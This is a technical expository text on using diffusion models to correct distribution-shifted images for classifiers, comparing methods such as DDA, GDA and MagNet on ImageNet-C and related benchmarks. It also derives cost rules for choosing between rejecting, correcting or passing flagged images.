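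## Correcting images with a diffusion model trained on clean data

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images like those in its training data. It can correct images with shifts that nobody anticipated, because its training requires only clean images and noise that a program adds to them. To correct an image, the system adds noise until the shift is hard to make out, and the model then removes the noise. Since the model has learned to produce only clean images, the result should look clean.

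### Adding noise and removing it

Training uses a fixed series of noise levels, often 1,000. With pixel values between −1 and 1, a clean image $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$ give the noisy image at step $n$:

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_n = \prod_{s=1}^{n}(1-\beta_s).$$

Each $\beta_s$ is a small number that sets how much noise step $s$ adds. The formula gives $x_n$ in one calculation, without the steps in between. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_n$ and $n$ and learns to predict the noise, with the squared error as its training loss. Solving the first equation for $x_0$ then gives an estimate of the clean image:

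$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_n - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_n, n)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}}.$$

This estimate is rough when the image is very noisy, so the model removes only a little noise at a time and predicts again after each step.

In a common schedule, $\beta_s$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. The noisy image at step 150 is 0.89 times the original plus 0.46 times the noise. At step 500 the factors are 0.28 and 0.96. If a shift changes one pixel by 0.5, the remaining difference is about as large as a typical noise value at step 150, but only a seventh as large at step 500. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Everything to the Synthetic*, cite a proof that the difference between the distributions of clean and shifted images never grows as noise increases. They consider at least 500 of 1,000 steps necessary to remove the shifts they study.

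### Too little noise and too much

The main choice is the number of noise steps, $N$. The model reproduces the shift if $N is too small to hide it, but too large an $N$ also hides the animal, and the model may then generate a different one. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to choose a good value because the class and the shift often affect the same parts of an image.

Noise hides small details before large patterns, so some shifts are much harder to remove than others. At step 500, a change of 0.5 in a single pixel is lost. But if dusk darkens a whole block of 64 × 64 pixels by 0.5, the block's average still differs by 0.14, while the noise in that average has a standard deviation of only 0.015. The noisy image still clearly shows a dark scene, and a model trained on some dark photographs is unlikely to brighten it. The deer's antlers, which may be only a few pixels wide, can disappear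 at the same noise level, so the noise may erase evidence of the class before it erases the shift. Random noise from a poor camera sensor is easier to remove, because it affects the fine detail and the animal's outline survives the added noise.

### DDA step by step

DDA, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, tries to preserve the class by comparing the image with the original throughout the denoising. For an input image $x_0$, it works as follows:

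1. It adds noise up to step $N$.
2. The diffusion model removes a little noise and proposes an image $\tilde{x}_{n-1}$.
3. DDA estimates the finished image $\hat{x}_0$ and passes both this estimate and the original through a low-pass filter $\phi$. The filter shrinks an image by a factor of 4 and enlarges it again, which leaves only the coarse structure.
4. It changes the proposal to make the two filtered images more alike:

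$$x_{n-1} = \tilde{x}_{n-1} - w\,\nabla_{x_n}\lVert \phi(x_0) - \phi(\hat{x}_0)\rVert_2.$$

5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.
6. The classifier labels both the original and the corrected image, and DDA averages the two sets of probabilities.

The weight $w$ is 6 by default. The guidance in steps 3 and 4 greatly affects accuracy on some corruptions. On images with shot noise, a grainy pattern typical of low light, a ResNet-50 classified 19.5% correctly after noising and denoising alone and 48.7% with guidance. With glass blur, guidance lowered accuracy from 13.9% to 12.0%. Shrinking the images by a factor of 8 instead of 4 raised accuracy on glass blur to 19.7% but lowered it on shot noise to 40.4%. The best setting therefore depends on the shift, which the operator does not know in advance.

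Averaging the classifier's probabilities for the original and corrected images can protect against failed corrections. Suppose the classifier gives the original dusk photograph probabilities of 50% for "horse" and 40% for "deer", and the corrected version 15% and 75%. The averages are 32.5% and 57.5%, so the answer is "deer". If the correction had erased the animal and left the classifier undecided among all classes, the answer would have been "horse", as it was for the original. Averaging does not help if the classifier is confidently wrong about the corrected image.

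### Results on ImageNet-C

Gao and colleagues tested DDA on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest of five strengths. They compared it with DiffPure, a diffusion method designed to remove adversarial alterations. DiffPure adds 150 steps of noise and removes it without guidance. Swin and ConvNeXt are newer families of classifiers than ResNet, and a B in a model's name marks a larger version than a T.

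| Classifier | No correction | DiffPure | DDA, corrected image only | DDA with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 16.8% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 24.8% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 28.8% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| Swin-B | 40.5% | 28.9% | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6% | 32.7% | 42.8% | 49.4% |

DDA with averaging improved every classifier, while DiffPure made every one worse. Without averaging, though, the two largest classifiers did worse on DDA's corrected images than on the corrupted originals. ConvNeXt-T did equally well on both, so its entire 4.9-point gain came from combining two predictions with different errors. Part of that gain might be possible without a diffusion model. Averaging the predictions for the corrupted image and its mirror image would test this with little compute.

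DDA also recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to corruption. ResNet-50 classifies 76.6% of clean images correctly, so DDA recovered about a fifth of its loss. For ConvNeXt-T, it recovered about a ninth. The GAN translators recovered far more, but each did so only on the one known shift it was trained on.

A second test used ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. Although DDA needs no examples of a shift, it did not help every classifier with these corruptions. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4% but lowered Swin-T's from 44.2% to 43.8% and ConvNeXt-T's from 47.2% to 46.3%.

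### Noise, blur and fog

The average over 15 corruptions hides that DDA helps on some and hurts on others. Guo and colleagues ran DDA with averaging on ConvNeXt-B and reported accuracy for each corruption separately. DDA raised accuracy on seven corruptions, lowered it on seven and left it unchanged on one. The table shows some of these results.

| Corruption | No correction | DDA |
|---|---|---|
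| Gaussian noise | 48.0% | 59.9% |
| Pixelation | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| Elastic distortion | 29.5% | 46.9% |
| Defocus blur | 32.4% | 30.7% |
| Raised brightness | 75.1% | 71.0% |
| Reduced contrast | 52.0% | 48.1% |
| Fog | 51.5% | 41.9% |

Gao and colleagues say that averaging prevents large drops on fog and contrast. It clearly reduces them, but a loss of almost ten points on fog is still large.

DDA's guidance contributes to these failures. Shrinking an image by a factor of 4 roughly averages each block of 16 pixels. This cuts independent pixel noise to a quarter but leaves fog as dense as before, so each guidance step pulls the fog back into the image. *SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a photograph of a European fire salamander with frost added. A ResNet-50 labelled it as a spider, with the right class among its top five. DDA made the frost pattern stronger, the label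 became "spider web", and the right class fell out of the top 25. None of the corruptions in ImageNet-C reproduces dusk, but the results for fog, contrast and brightness suggest that DDA would do little to correct the image of the deer.

*GDA* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the low-pass guidance with three losses that steer the denoising, in order to handle more kinds of shift. The first uses CLIP to move the image closer to a phrase such as "real photo". The second keeps each patch of the image similar to the same patch in the original. The third is lower when the classifier labels 16 altered copies of the image confidently and consistently. If the classifier is no more certain about the result than about the original, GDA discards the correction.

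The next table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C at medium strength, the third of five levels. "Digital" covers contrast, compression, pixelation and elastic distortion.

| Corruption group | No correction | DiffPure | DDA, 10 steps | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 23.6% | 17.0% | 33.4% | 37.0% |
| Blur | 30.5% | 9.3% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Weather | 45.1% | 11.4% | 39.7% | 46.5% |
| Digital | 50.1% | 25.6% | 47.9% | 52.0% |

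DDA helped only with noise and did worse than no correction in the other three groups. This comparison puts DDA at a disadvantage because Tsai and colleagues ran it with 10 denoising steps instead of its usual 50. DDA's effect also depended on the classifier, since the 10-step version improved ConvNeXt-T in all four groups but made Swin-T worse in three, including noise.

GDA's gains on blur and digital corruptions are probably smaller than those in the table. Another comparison in the same paper lists 32.4% for blur and 51.0% for digital corruptions, and the reported overall average of 41.7% fits these lower values. With them, GDA would gain 13 points on noise but less than two in each of the other groups. At the highest strength, GDA averaged 31.8% with ResNet-50 and 44.8% with ConvNeXt-T, 2.1 and 0.6 points above DDA.

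GDA's advantage is clearer when the style of the image changes. On ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 classified 37.0% of images correctly without correction, 42.0% with the full version of DDA and 44.5% with GDA. However, the researchers chose the weights of the three losses separately for different test sets. They used a style weight of 5,000 for ImageNet-R, and accuracy was only 38.6% with a weight of 1,000, which they used for sketches. An operator who doesn't know which shifts to expect cannot tune the weights this way.

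### Raising the noise until the classifier is confident

*Distribution Shift Inversion for Out of Distribution Prediction* sets the amount of noise separately for each image. The method first adds a little noise, removes it with the diffusion model, and averages the classifier's logits for the original and the corrected image. If the top probability exceeds a threshold, the method accepts the answer. Otherwise it starts again with more noise. At the highest noise level, it accepts the answer regardless of the probability.

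Adapting the noise level to each image makes sense because images differ in how much noise they tolerate, and accuracy in the paper's tests was highest at a medium level. The researchers used PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They trained classifiers on three of these styles and tested them on the fourth. Averaged over ten training methods, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on sketches and 0.8 on photographs. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes, the average gain was only 0.84 points.

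Correction is riskier when the classifier is already doing well. On average, 94.52% of the classifier's right answers stayed right after correction, and 28.17% of its wrong ones became right. At these rates, a classifier that starts at 62% accuracy would lose 3.4 points and gain 10.7. One that starts at 90% would lose 4.9 points and gain 2.8, so correction would lower its accuracy. The rates vary between kinds of images, however, and accuracy on photographs still rose slightly from about 94%.

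The stopping rule can also turn uncertain errors into confident ones. With enough noise, nothing of the original image is left, and the diffusion model produces a clean image of some class. The classifier will usually be confident about that image, although its label has nothing to do with the original. The paper's proof bounds the distance between the distributions of corrected and clean images, but it does not show that correction preserves an image's class. The part of the bound that depends on the shift vanishes as the image becomes pure noise, even though the original class is then lost.

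Replacing the classifier's confidence with an OOD score would not solve this, because the detector would also accept a clean image of the wrong animal. Limiting the noise is safer. The operator should also measure the accuracy of accepted answers at each noise level and stop at the level where correction begins to do more harm than good.

The translators in these experiments were also trained on more than the classifier's training images. For PACS, Office-Home and ImageNet, the researchers started from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a large collection of web pictures that includes many drawings and cartoons, and trained it further on their own data. Another test avoided this outside data by using simple coloured shapes and a diffusion model trained from scratch. The classifiers had learned to rely on colour, which no longer matched the shape in the test images. Correction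 raised accuracy from about 47% to more than 89% for eight of the ten training methods, but by less than two percentage points for the other two.

### Clean accuracy when every image is corrected

Diffusion methods usually correct every image without first running a detector. To measure the effect on clean images, Guo and colleagues ran DDA on ImageNet's validation photographs and classified only the corrected versions. At 500 noise steps, Swin-B's accuracy fell from 83.4% to 61.6% and ConvNeXt-B's from 83.9% to 65.1%. At 1,000 steps, their accuracies were 38.5% and 41.5%, respectively.

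Guo and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the corrected photographs and the originals. They conclude that the classifiers respond to subtle traces of the diffusion model rather than to poor image quality. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because training the classifiers further on images that had been through the diffusion model recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost at 500 steps (6.0 points for Swin-B and 5.5 for ConvNeXt-B). Some of the remaining loss may come from lost or invented details. Gao and colleagues show a clean photograph of a peacock to which the diffusion model added details.

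A detector limits this damage to the clean images it wrongly flags. If it flags 5% of clean images and correction lowers accuracy on those by 18.8 points on average, ConvNeXt-B loses 0.9 points across all clean images instead of 18.8. The actual loss may differ because the flagged images are not a random sample.

The detector also lowers the share of incoming images that must be corrupted for correction to raise overall accuracy. With averaging, DDA raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on the strongest corruptions by 3.8 points. If correction lowers accuracy on clean images by an average of 18.8 points, correcting every image raises overall accuracy only when more than 83% of them are corrupted. With a filter that flags 90% of corrupted images and 5% of clean ones, the limit falls to 22%. Both limits are too high, because the 18.8-point loss was measured without averaging. If averaging reduced the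 loss to 5 points, the limits would be 57% and 7%. An operator therefore needs to measure accuracy on clean images with averaging before choosing between these designs.

### Running time

A diffusion model runs its large network many times for each image. Gao and colleagues measured the average time per image with a ResNet-50 on a consumer graphics card from 2018. MEMO, which they included for comparison, briefly adjusts the classifier's weights for each image instead of changing the image.

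| Method | Time per image | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 0.7 s | 24.7% |
| DDA, accelerated | 2.4 s | 27.0% |
| DDA | 13.5 s | 29.7% |
| DiffPure | 31.7 s | 16.8% |

The accelerated version takes fewer, larger denoising steps and keeps about three quarters of DDA's gain over no correction in less than a fifth of the time. Tsai and colleagues report 3.5 seconds for GDA. Simply cutting DDA to 10 steps reduced its time to 2.1 seconds, but ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R fell to 24.2%, compared with 37.0% without correction.

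Correcting 10,000 images at 13.5 seconds each takes 37.5 hours, so a single card could not keep up with that many images a day. The filter in the earlier example flags 585 of them, and correcting those takes about 2.2 hours, or 23 minutes with accelerated DDA. Newer hardware shortens all these times, but the filter still reduces the diffusion work by about 94%. Anyone waiting for the classification of a flagged image still has to wait for the full correction.

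### Training the classifier on corrected images

Guo and colleagues call their method of further training synthetic-domain alignment. One diffusion model generates 50,000 labelled images from the class names. The translator's diffusion model then adds noise to these images and removes it, as it will when correcting incoming images, and a copy of the classifier trains on the results. In use, the original classifier labels the incoming image, the retrained copy labels the corrected one, and the system averages the two classifiers' probabilities.

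On ImageNet-C at the highest corruption strength, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 29.7% with DDA to 32.5%, and ConvNeXt-T's from 44.2% to 47.0%. ResNet-50 reached 31.9% with only 1,000 training images, one per class, so the copy seems to learn more about how corrected images look than about the classes themselves. The method also suits an input filter, because images that pass the filter can still go to the original classifier alone.

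It does not remove DDA's weakness on large-scale changes. With ConvNeXt-B, accuracy on fog was 44.6%, better than DDA's 41.9% but below the 51.5% without correction. On reduced contrast, accuracy was 45.4%, lower than DDA's 48.1%.

Guo and colleagues also tested LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, by asking it to choose the right class from four options. After training on clean images for this task, it answered 91.2% of questions about corrupted images correctly, both with and without DDA. With synthetic-domain alignment, it reached 93.6%. Correction can still help a classifier that is already accurate on corrupted images, but the gain in this test was only 2.4 percentage points.

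### Steering the denoising and updating the classifier

More recent methods mostly change how the denoising is guided. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes two, FDD and FOCUS, that treat fine detail and large patterns separately to preserve the parts of the image that matter for the task. SteeringTTA, by Yu and colleagues, denoises four copies of the image in parallel and scores them using the classifier's output. At intervals it can drop lower-scoring copies and duplicate the better ones. At first it favours copies that keep the classes to which the classifier gave high probability for the original image, and later it favours copies that the classifier assigns clearly to one class.

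On a small part of ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's accuracy was 18.41% without correction, 31.07% with DDA and 31.57% with SteeringTTA. The two methods differ by about 38 correct answers out of 7,500, which may be due to chance because the researchers ran each experiment only once. When Yu and colleagues gave SteeringTTA the true labels and let it select the copies that best matched them, accuracy rose only to 33.45%. On fog, accuracy was 18.2% even with the true labels, below the 21.4% without correction. Better selection therefore cannot help much if the diffusion model rarely produces a good copy.

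A diffusion model can also help update the classifier instead of the image. *Exploring Structured Semantic Priors Underlying Diffusion Score for Test-time Adaptation* (2025) reports that its method, DUSA, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 21.9 points for a ResNet-50 and 15.7 for ConvNeXt-L. The ResNet-50 gain is larger than those of DDA and synthetic-domain alignment, but DUSA was tested on a different version of the network. The test used one corruption at a time, and the classifier could adapt to each over many images.

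Real images may arrive in a less favorable order. Guo and colleagues compared ten older methods that update the classifier across twelve settings, some with unevenly mixed classes or corruptions. Seven did worse on average than the unchanged ResNet-50, which reached 18.3%, and the best of the ten reached 30.3%. DDA reached 29.3% and synthetic-domain alignment 31.6%. The comparison did not include DUSA, so an operator considering it should first test it on images in the order they arrive.

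## Deciding whether to reject or correct

An operator who can both reject and correct has to choose between them, usually without knowing what made a flagged image unusual. Comparing the expected costs gives a rule for this choice. It uses three numbers:

- $s$ is the share of flagged images that show unknown classes (in this section, $s$ is not the detector's score);
- $r$ is the classifier's accuracy on the other flagged images after correction;
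- $c$ is the cost of rejecting an image, if a wrong answer costs 1.

### The costs of rejecting, correcting and passing

Rejecting a flagged image costs $c$. Correcting it gives a right answer only if the image shows a known class and the classifier recognises that class in the corrected version. This happens for a share $(1-s)r$ of flagged images, so correction has an average cost of $1-(1-s)r$. It is cheaper than rejection if

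$$(1-s)\,r > 1-c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s < 1-\frac{1-c}{r}.$$

This is Chow's rule applied to a group of corrected images instead of a single one. The pix2pix translator of Amich and Eshete gives $r = 0.86$ on darkened CIFAR-10 images. With $c = 0.3$, correction is better than rejection only if fewer than about 19% of the flagged images show unknown classes. DDA, the diffusion method of Gao and colleagues, gives $r = 0.30$ for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. At that accuracy, correction is worse than rejection even if $s$ is zero, unless $c$ is above 0.7.

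The next table shows the largest $s$ at which correction still beats rejection. The middle row uses the accuracy of a stronger classifier, ConvNeXt-B, with DDA.

| Accuracy after correction | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.3$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | none | 19% | 42% | 77% |
| 0.49 | none | none | none | 59% |
| 0.30 | none | none | none | 33% |

The operator can also pass the flagged image to the classifier unchanged. If $b$ is the classifier's accuracy on uncorrected flagged images of known classes, passing has an expected loss of $1-(1-s)b$. Passing and correcting both give a wrong answer for every image of an unknown class, so $s$ does not affect the choice between them, and correcting is better if $r > b$. This holds for the darkened images, where $b$ is about 0.50. On fog, ConvNeXt-B classified 51.5% of images correctly when they were unchanged and 41.9% when they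 were corrected with DDA, so passing is better than correcting, but it is better than rejecting only if $c$ is above 0.485.

Some errors on unknown classes are worse than ordinary errors. If each costs $m$ instead of 1, correction is cheaper than rejection when

$$s\,m + (1-s)(1-r) < c.$$

With $r = 0.86$, $c = 0.3$ and $m = 3$, the limit on $s$ falls from 19% to 5.6%.

### Why a good translator can still lose

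The accuracy $r$ covers all flagged images of known classes, including clean images that the filter flags by mistake. The filter in the test-protocol example flags 700 images a day: 475 clean ones, 170 of known animals at dusk and 55 of unknown animals. Without correction, the classifier is right on 70% of the flagged clean images and 47% of the dusk images. Suppose a translator raises the classifier's accuracy on the dusk images to 86% and leaves it at 70% on the clean ones.

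| Response | Right answers | Wrong answers | Rejected | Cost with $c = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all | 412 | 288 | 0 | 288 |
| Correct all | 479 | 221 | 0 | 221 |
| Reject all | 0 | 0 | 700 | 210 |

Here $s$ is only 8%, but $r$ is 74% rather than 86%, because most of the flagged images are clean but hard for the classifier. Rejection has a slightly lower loss. With $c = 0.35$, rejecting all 700 would give a loss of 245, and correction would be better.

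The value of $s$ also depends on the mix of incoming images. In this example, unknown animals make up 1% of them. If that share rose to 4%, with the additional unknown animals replacing clean images, $s$ would increase from 8% to 26%. A detector that finds more of the unknown classes also raises $s$. If it flagged all 100 unknown animals instead of 55, $s$ would be 13%, and correcting every flagged image would be less attractive even though the detector had improved.

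The mix of flagged images also depends on the classifier. With a vision transformer, Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured an AUROC for the ReAct detector of 95.5% on unknown classes and 83.7% on corrupted images. With a ResNet-50, they measured 79.7% and 89.8%. The same detector may therefore produce a higher $s$ with the transformer, so an operator who replaces the classifier should measure $s$ again.

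### Measuring the rule's inputs

Published accuracies such as 0.86 and 0.30 only approximate $r$, because they are measured on whole test sets. The accuracy on flagged images alone could be higher or lower.

An operator can estimate $(1-s)r$, the share of flagged images that receive a right answer after correction, without estimating $s$ and $r$ separately. People label a random sample of flagged originals, and the operator counts how often the classifier's answer on the corrected version matches the label. If 150 of 200 match, the share is 75%, with a margin of about six points, so the true share could still be below the 70% that $c = 0.3$ requires. With 300 matches in a sample of 400, the margin is about four points, and correction is probably the better response.

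Recording $s$ is still useful because it shows why correction fails. A better translator can raise $r$, but it cannot produce right answers for unknown classes.

### What correction does to an unknown class

Correcting an image cannot produce a right answer if the classifier was not trained on its class, and it does further harm if it removes the evidence that the class was unknown. For example, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 has learned to produce deer and horses but not kangaroos. When it denoises a picture of a kangaroo, it may keep the pose and the grass but replace the head and legs with those of a deer. The classifier then labels the picture "deer" with high confidence, and a person who sees only the corrected picture may agree.

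This would be certain if the translator worked perfectly by the usual standard, so that its outputs had exactly the same distribution as clean images even when the inputs were kangaroos. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would then flag 5% of the corrected kangaroos, however good the detector was. It would flag about three of the 55 unknown animals in the example again.

Translators that change an image less may preserve more evidence of what it originally showed. A pix2pix model that has only learned to brighten dark pictures will probably leave a kangaroo's outline unchanged. DDA keeps the coarse structure of the original, but its diffusion model fills in details, and these can be the main difference between a kangaroo and a deer.

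None of the correction experiments described above measured what happens to unknown classes, so the size of this danger is uncertain.

A test could correct flagged images of unknown classes and record each image's OOD score and top softmax probability before and after. People who have not seen the originals should also name the object in each corrected image. If they often name a class the classifier knows, the translator has removed the visible evidence of the unknown class. If they still recognise a kangaroo but the detector no longer flags the image, the detector has failed.

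Photographs with several known objects have a similar problem. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, a translator might remove the cat and leave a convincing picture of a dog, which would have a clear label even though the original does not.

### Keeping the original image and score

The simplest precaution is to store the original image and its OOD score. A reviewer can then judge what the camera recorded, and the system can use the original score to decide whether to attempt correction. For example, it could pass images with scores up to 0.60, correct those between 0.60 and 0.85, and reject those above 0.85.

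This works only if images of unknown classes tend to have higher scores than images that correction can help. Often they do not, because many detectors give higher scores to images in an unfamiliar style than to images of an unfamiliar class. With such a detector, an upper threshold may reject the image of the deer at dusk and send the image of the kangaroo to the translator.

The score can also depend on details that should not affect the response, such as the colour of an ink mark on a skin photograph. Anthony and colleagues therefore question the common assumption that images are easier to detect the less they resemble the training data. An upper threshold relies on this assumption, so the operator has to test the assumption on the shifts they expect.

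### Scoring the corrected image

The system can run the detector again after correction and reject images that still score above the threshold. Amich and Eshete suggested withholding some answers but did not test the idea, and this would be one way to do it.

Suppose 80 of 100 flagged images show known classes and 20 show unknown ones. After correction, the classifier is right on 68 of the 80. If each error adds 1 to the loss and each rejection adds $c = 0.3$, correcting all 100 images gives a loss of 32, while rejecting them all gives 30. Now suppose a second check rejects ten known-class images, eight of them misclassified, and six unknown-class images. The system classifies the other 84 with 18 errors, and the total loss falls to $18 + 16 \times 0.3 = 22.8$.

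If a stronger diffusion model makes the unknown animals look clean, the second check might reject only one of them. With the same results on known classes, the cost rises to $23 + 11 \times 0.3 = 26.3$. The check detects failed corrections, but a kangaroo turned into a convincing deer passes as a successful one. The check is still worthwhile in this example because most of the known-class images it rejects would have been misclassified.

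The second score needs its own threshold. Translators can leave traces that the detector reacts to even when the class is right, and the first threshold would then reject good corrections. The operator should choose the new threshold using labelled, corrected images, including some from unknown classes.

### Comparing predictions before and after correction

A large change in the classifier's prediction can also be a warning. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, proposed this check for a defence against adversarial images. They compare the class probabilities before and after a translator with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

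$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The divergence is zero if the probabilities are the same and at most 0.693 with natural logarithms. A translator that barely changes clean images should barely change the classifier's predictions for them. An adversarial image depends on small alterations that the translator may disturb, so the prediction can change a lot even if the image changes little.

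For natural shifts, the same change can mean that correction has worked. The following invented probabilities illustrate this:

| Image | Before: deer, horse, other | After: deer, horse, other | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer at dusk | 40%, 50%, 10% | 75%, 15%, 10% | 0.077 |
| Kangaroo | 70%, 20%, 10% | 75%, 15%, 10% | 0.002 |

A rule that rejects large changes would withhold the corrected answer for the deer and accept the wrong one for the kangaroo. Rejecting small changes is no better, because many correctly classified images will keep their labels and would be rejected. The comparison is therefore most useful when the operator expects adversarial images.

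The divergence check also has a numerical weakness. If the classifier is almost certain of the same class both times, the divergence is close to zero even when the logits have changed considerably. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by a temperature before computing the probabilities. On CIFAR-10 they use two versions of the check, with temperatures of 10 and 40.

### Separating the two kinds of shift with HYBOOD

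A more direct solution would be to identify the kind of shift first, then correct images with covariate shift and reject those with semantic shift. Lee, Ahn and Choe (2025), in *HYBOOD*, try to separate the two kinds using a normalizing flow, an invertible network that computes a probability density for each image, and a small classifier that takes averages of the flow's internal features as input. Training needs only clean images and their labels.

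Lee and colleagues expect images with covariate shift to lie between clean images and unknown classes. Besides the density, they measure the Wasserstein distance between the features of training and test images. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. In their plots for handwritten digits, the densities separate clean digits, glass-blurred digits and pictures of clothing roughly as expected.

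They also rank corruptions by difficulty, adding up each corruption's place on three lists, based on the Wasserstein distance, the information that training and test features share, and the complexity of the images. A lower total means a harder corruption. On corrupted digits, fog came fifth, fourth and first, for a total of ten. The ranking can help an operator decide which types of corruption need a translator, but a filter has to decide about single images.

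The unknown classes in these experiments are easy to recognise, since clothing looks very different from digits, and house numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 images. Recognising a kangaroo among deer would be much harder. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the density alone contains no information about classes, and that the hardest corruptions may not fall between clean images and unknown classes. The model could then treat heavy fog as more unusual than an unfamiliar animal in clear weather.

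An imperfect separation can still reduce costs. Suppose 30% of flagged images show unknown classes, with $r = 0.86$ and $c = 0.3$. For 100 flagged images, the costs are:

| Response | Cost |
|---|---|
| Correct all | 39.8 |
| Reject all | 30.0 |
| Separate, 60% right on each kind | 31.7 |
| Separate, 80% right on each kind | 25.2 |
| Separate without mistakes | 18.8 |

The separation has to be right on more than about 65% of each kind of image to beat rejecting everything. This calculation assumes that mistakes in separating the images are unrelated to mistakes in classifying them. The images hardest to separate may also be hard to classify, so the operator should measure how well the complete system performs.

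Training on images from actual use could make it easier to separate covariate-shifted images from unknown ones. Lee and colleagues describe SCONE, a 2023 method that learns from labelled clean images and an unlabelled mixture of clean, covariate-shifted and unknown images. It aims to classify the covariate-shifted images correctly while detecting the unknown ones. The method suits a system that has already collected such a mixture better than one that faces new shifts.

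### MagNet's near and far images

Meng and Chen's MagNet was an early system that combined rejection and correction. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. Because they train only on clean images, they should rebuild clean images well and foreign ones poorly. The reconstruction error therefore serves as an OOD score:

$$E(x) = \lVert x - ae(x)\rVert_p.$$

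MagNet rejects an image if the reconstruction error or the change in the classifier's prediction is too large. An autoencoder called the reformer then rebuilds every remaining image, and the classifier labels the result. MagNet thus rejects images far from the training data and corrects those near it. It sets its thresholds on clean validation images, and for CIFAR-10 it tolerated false-alarm rates of 0.5% for the reconstruction error and 1% for the change in prediction.

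MagNet changes even the clean images that pass its detectors, unlike a filter that corrects only flagged images. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%, with rejected clean images counted as errors. In a separate experiment without detectors, eight similar reformers lowered clean accuracy to between 88.7% and 89.3%, a loss of about one to two points from correction alone. False alarms therefore probably caused much of the loss in the full system.

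MagNet's reported accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images ranged from 76.3% to 100%, depending on the attack. This accuracy counts both correct classifications and rejections as successes, so a system that rejected every adversarial image would score 100% without correcting any. An operator therefore cannot get $r$ for the decision rule from these figures and needs separate counts of the images rejected and the images classified correctly.

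Meng and Chen found that accuracy fell sharply when the attacker knew MagNet's parameters. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reports that the system was defeated in later evaluation.

Treating near and far images differently remains a useful idea for natural shifts, but an image's distance from the training images does not determine how likely the classifier is to label it correctly. If a classifier was trained on deer but not kangaroos, the rule could correct a kangaroo that is near the training images and reject a deer in fog that is far from them. MagNet's experiments cover clean and adversarial images, so they do not show how often the rule makes such mistakes under natural shifts.

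### Tramèr's reduction from rejection to correction

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that the difference in difficulty between rejecting adversarial images and correcting them is smaller than it seems. Rejection seems easier because the system only has to recognise that something is wrong.

Consider a classifier with a reject option. Call it robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $e$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $e$ of $x$, either gives the right label or rejects. Tramèr uses it to build a second classifier that never rejects. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, the second classifier does the following:

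1. If the original classifier accepts $\hat{x}$, output its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

The new classifier is robust at distance $e/2$ on the same clean images. To see why, suppose $\hat{x}$ is within $e/2$ of $x$. If the original classifier accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is also within $e$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is close enough and the original classifier accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but the triangle inequality gives

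$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac e2 + \frac e2 = e.$$

The original classifier accepts $x'$ and is robust at distance $e$, so the label of $x'$ is also right.

Error-correcting codes can likewise detect more errors than they can correct. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect one or two changed bits, because those changes never turn one valid message into the other. The receiver corrects errors by choosing the nearest valid message, which works only if no more than one bit has changed.

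The search in step 2 is a form of correction, since it replaces a rejected image with a nearby accepted one. It is far too slow to use directly, because with changes of up to four brightness levels, each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has up to nine options, giving about $10^{2931}$ images to search. A translator is much faster, but its output may not keep the right class.

Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at $e/2$ without a reject option can be turned into one robust at $e$ with a reject option. The new classifier rejects an image if the original classifier gives a different label to any other image within $e/2$ of it. This also requires an impractical search, and the new classifier may reject clean images that the original labels correctly.

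A fast detector implies only a very slow classifier, so the results do not rule out practical detectors or show that detection takes as much computation as classification. However, building that classifier from the detector needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that there is no known way to gain much robustness through slow computation alone, so a very strong detection result should raise the same doubts as a very strong classification result.

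For example, a claim of 90% accuracy with a reject option at 8/255 implies a slow classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr cites a best accuracy of about 79% at that distance for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data. He compared 14 published detection defences this way, and 12 implied classifiers much more robust than the best known at the time. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks, so their reported detection rates may not hold in the worst case.

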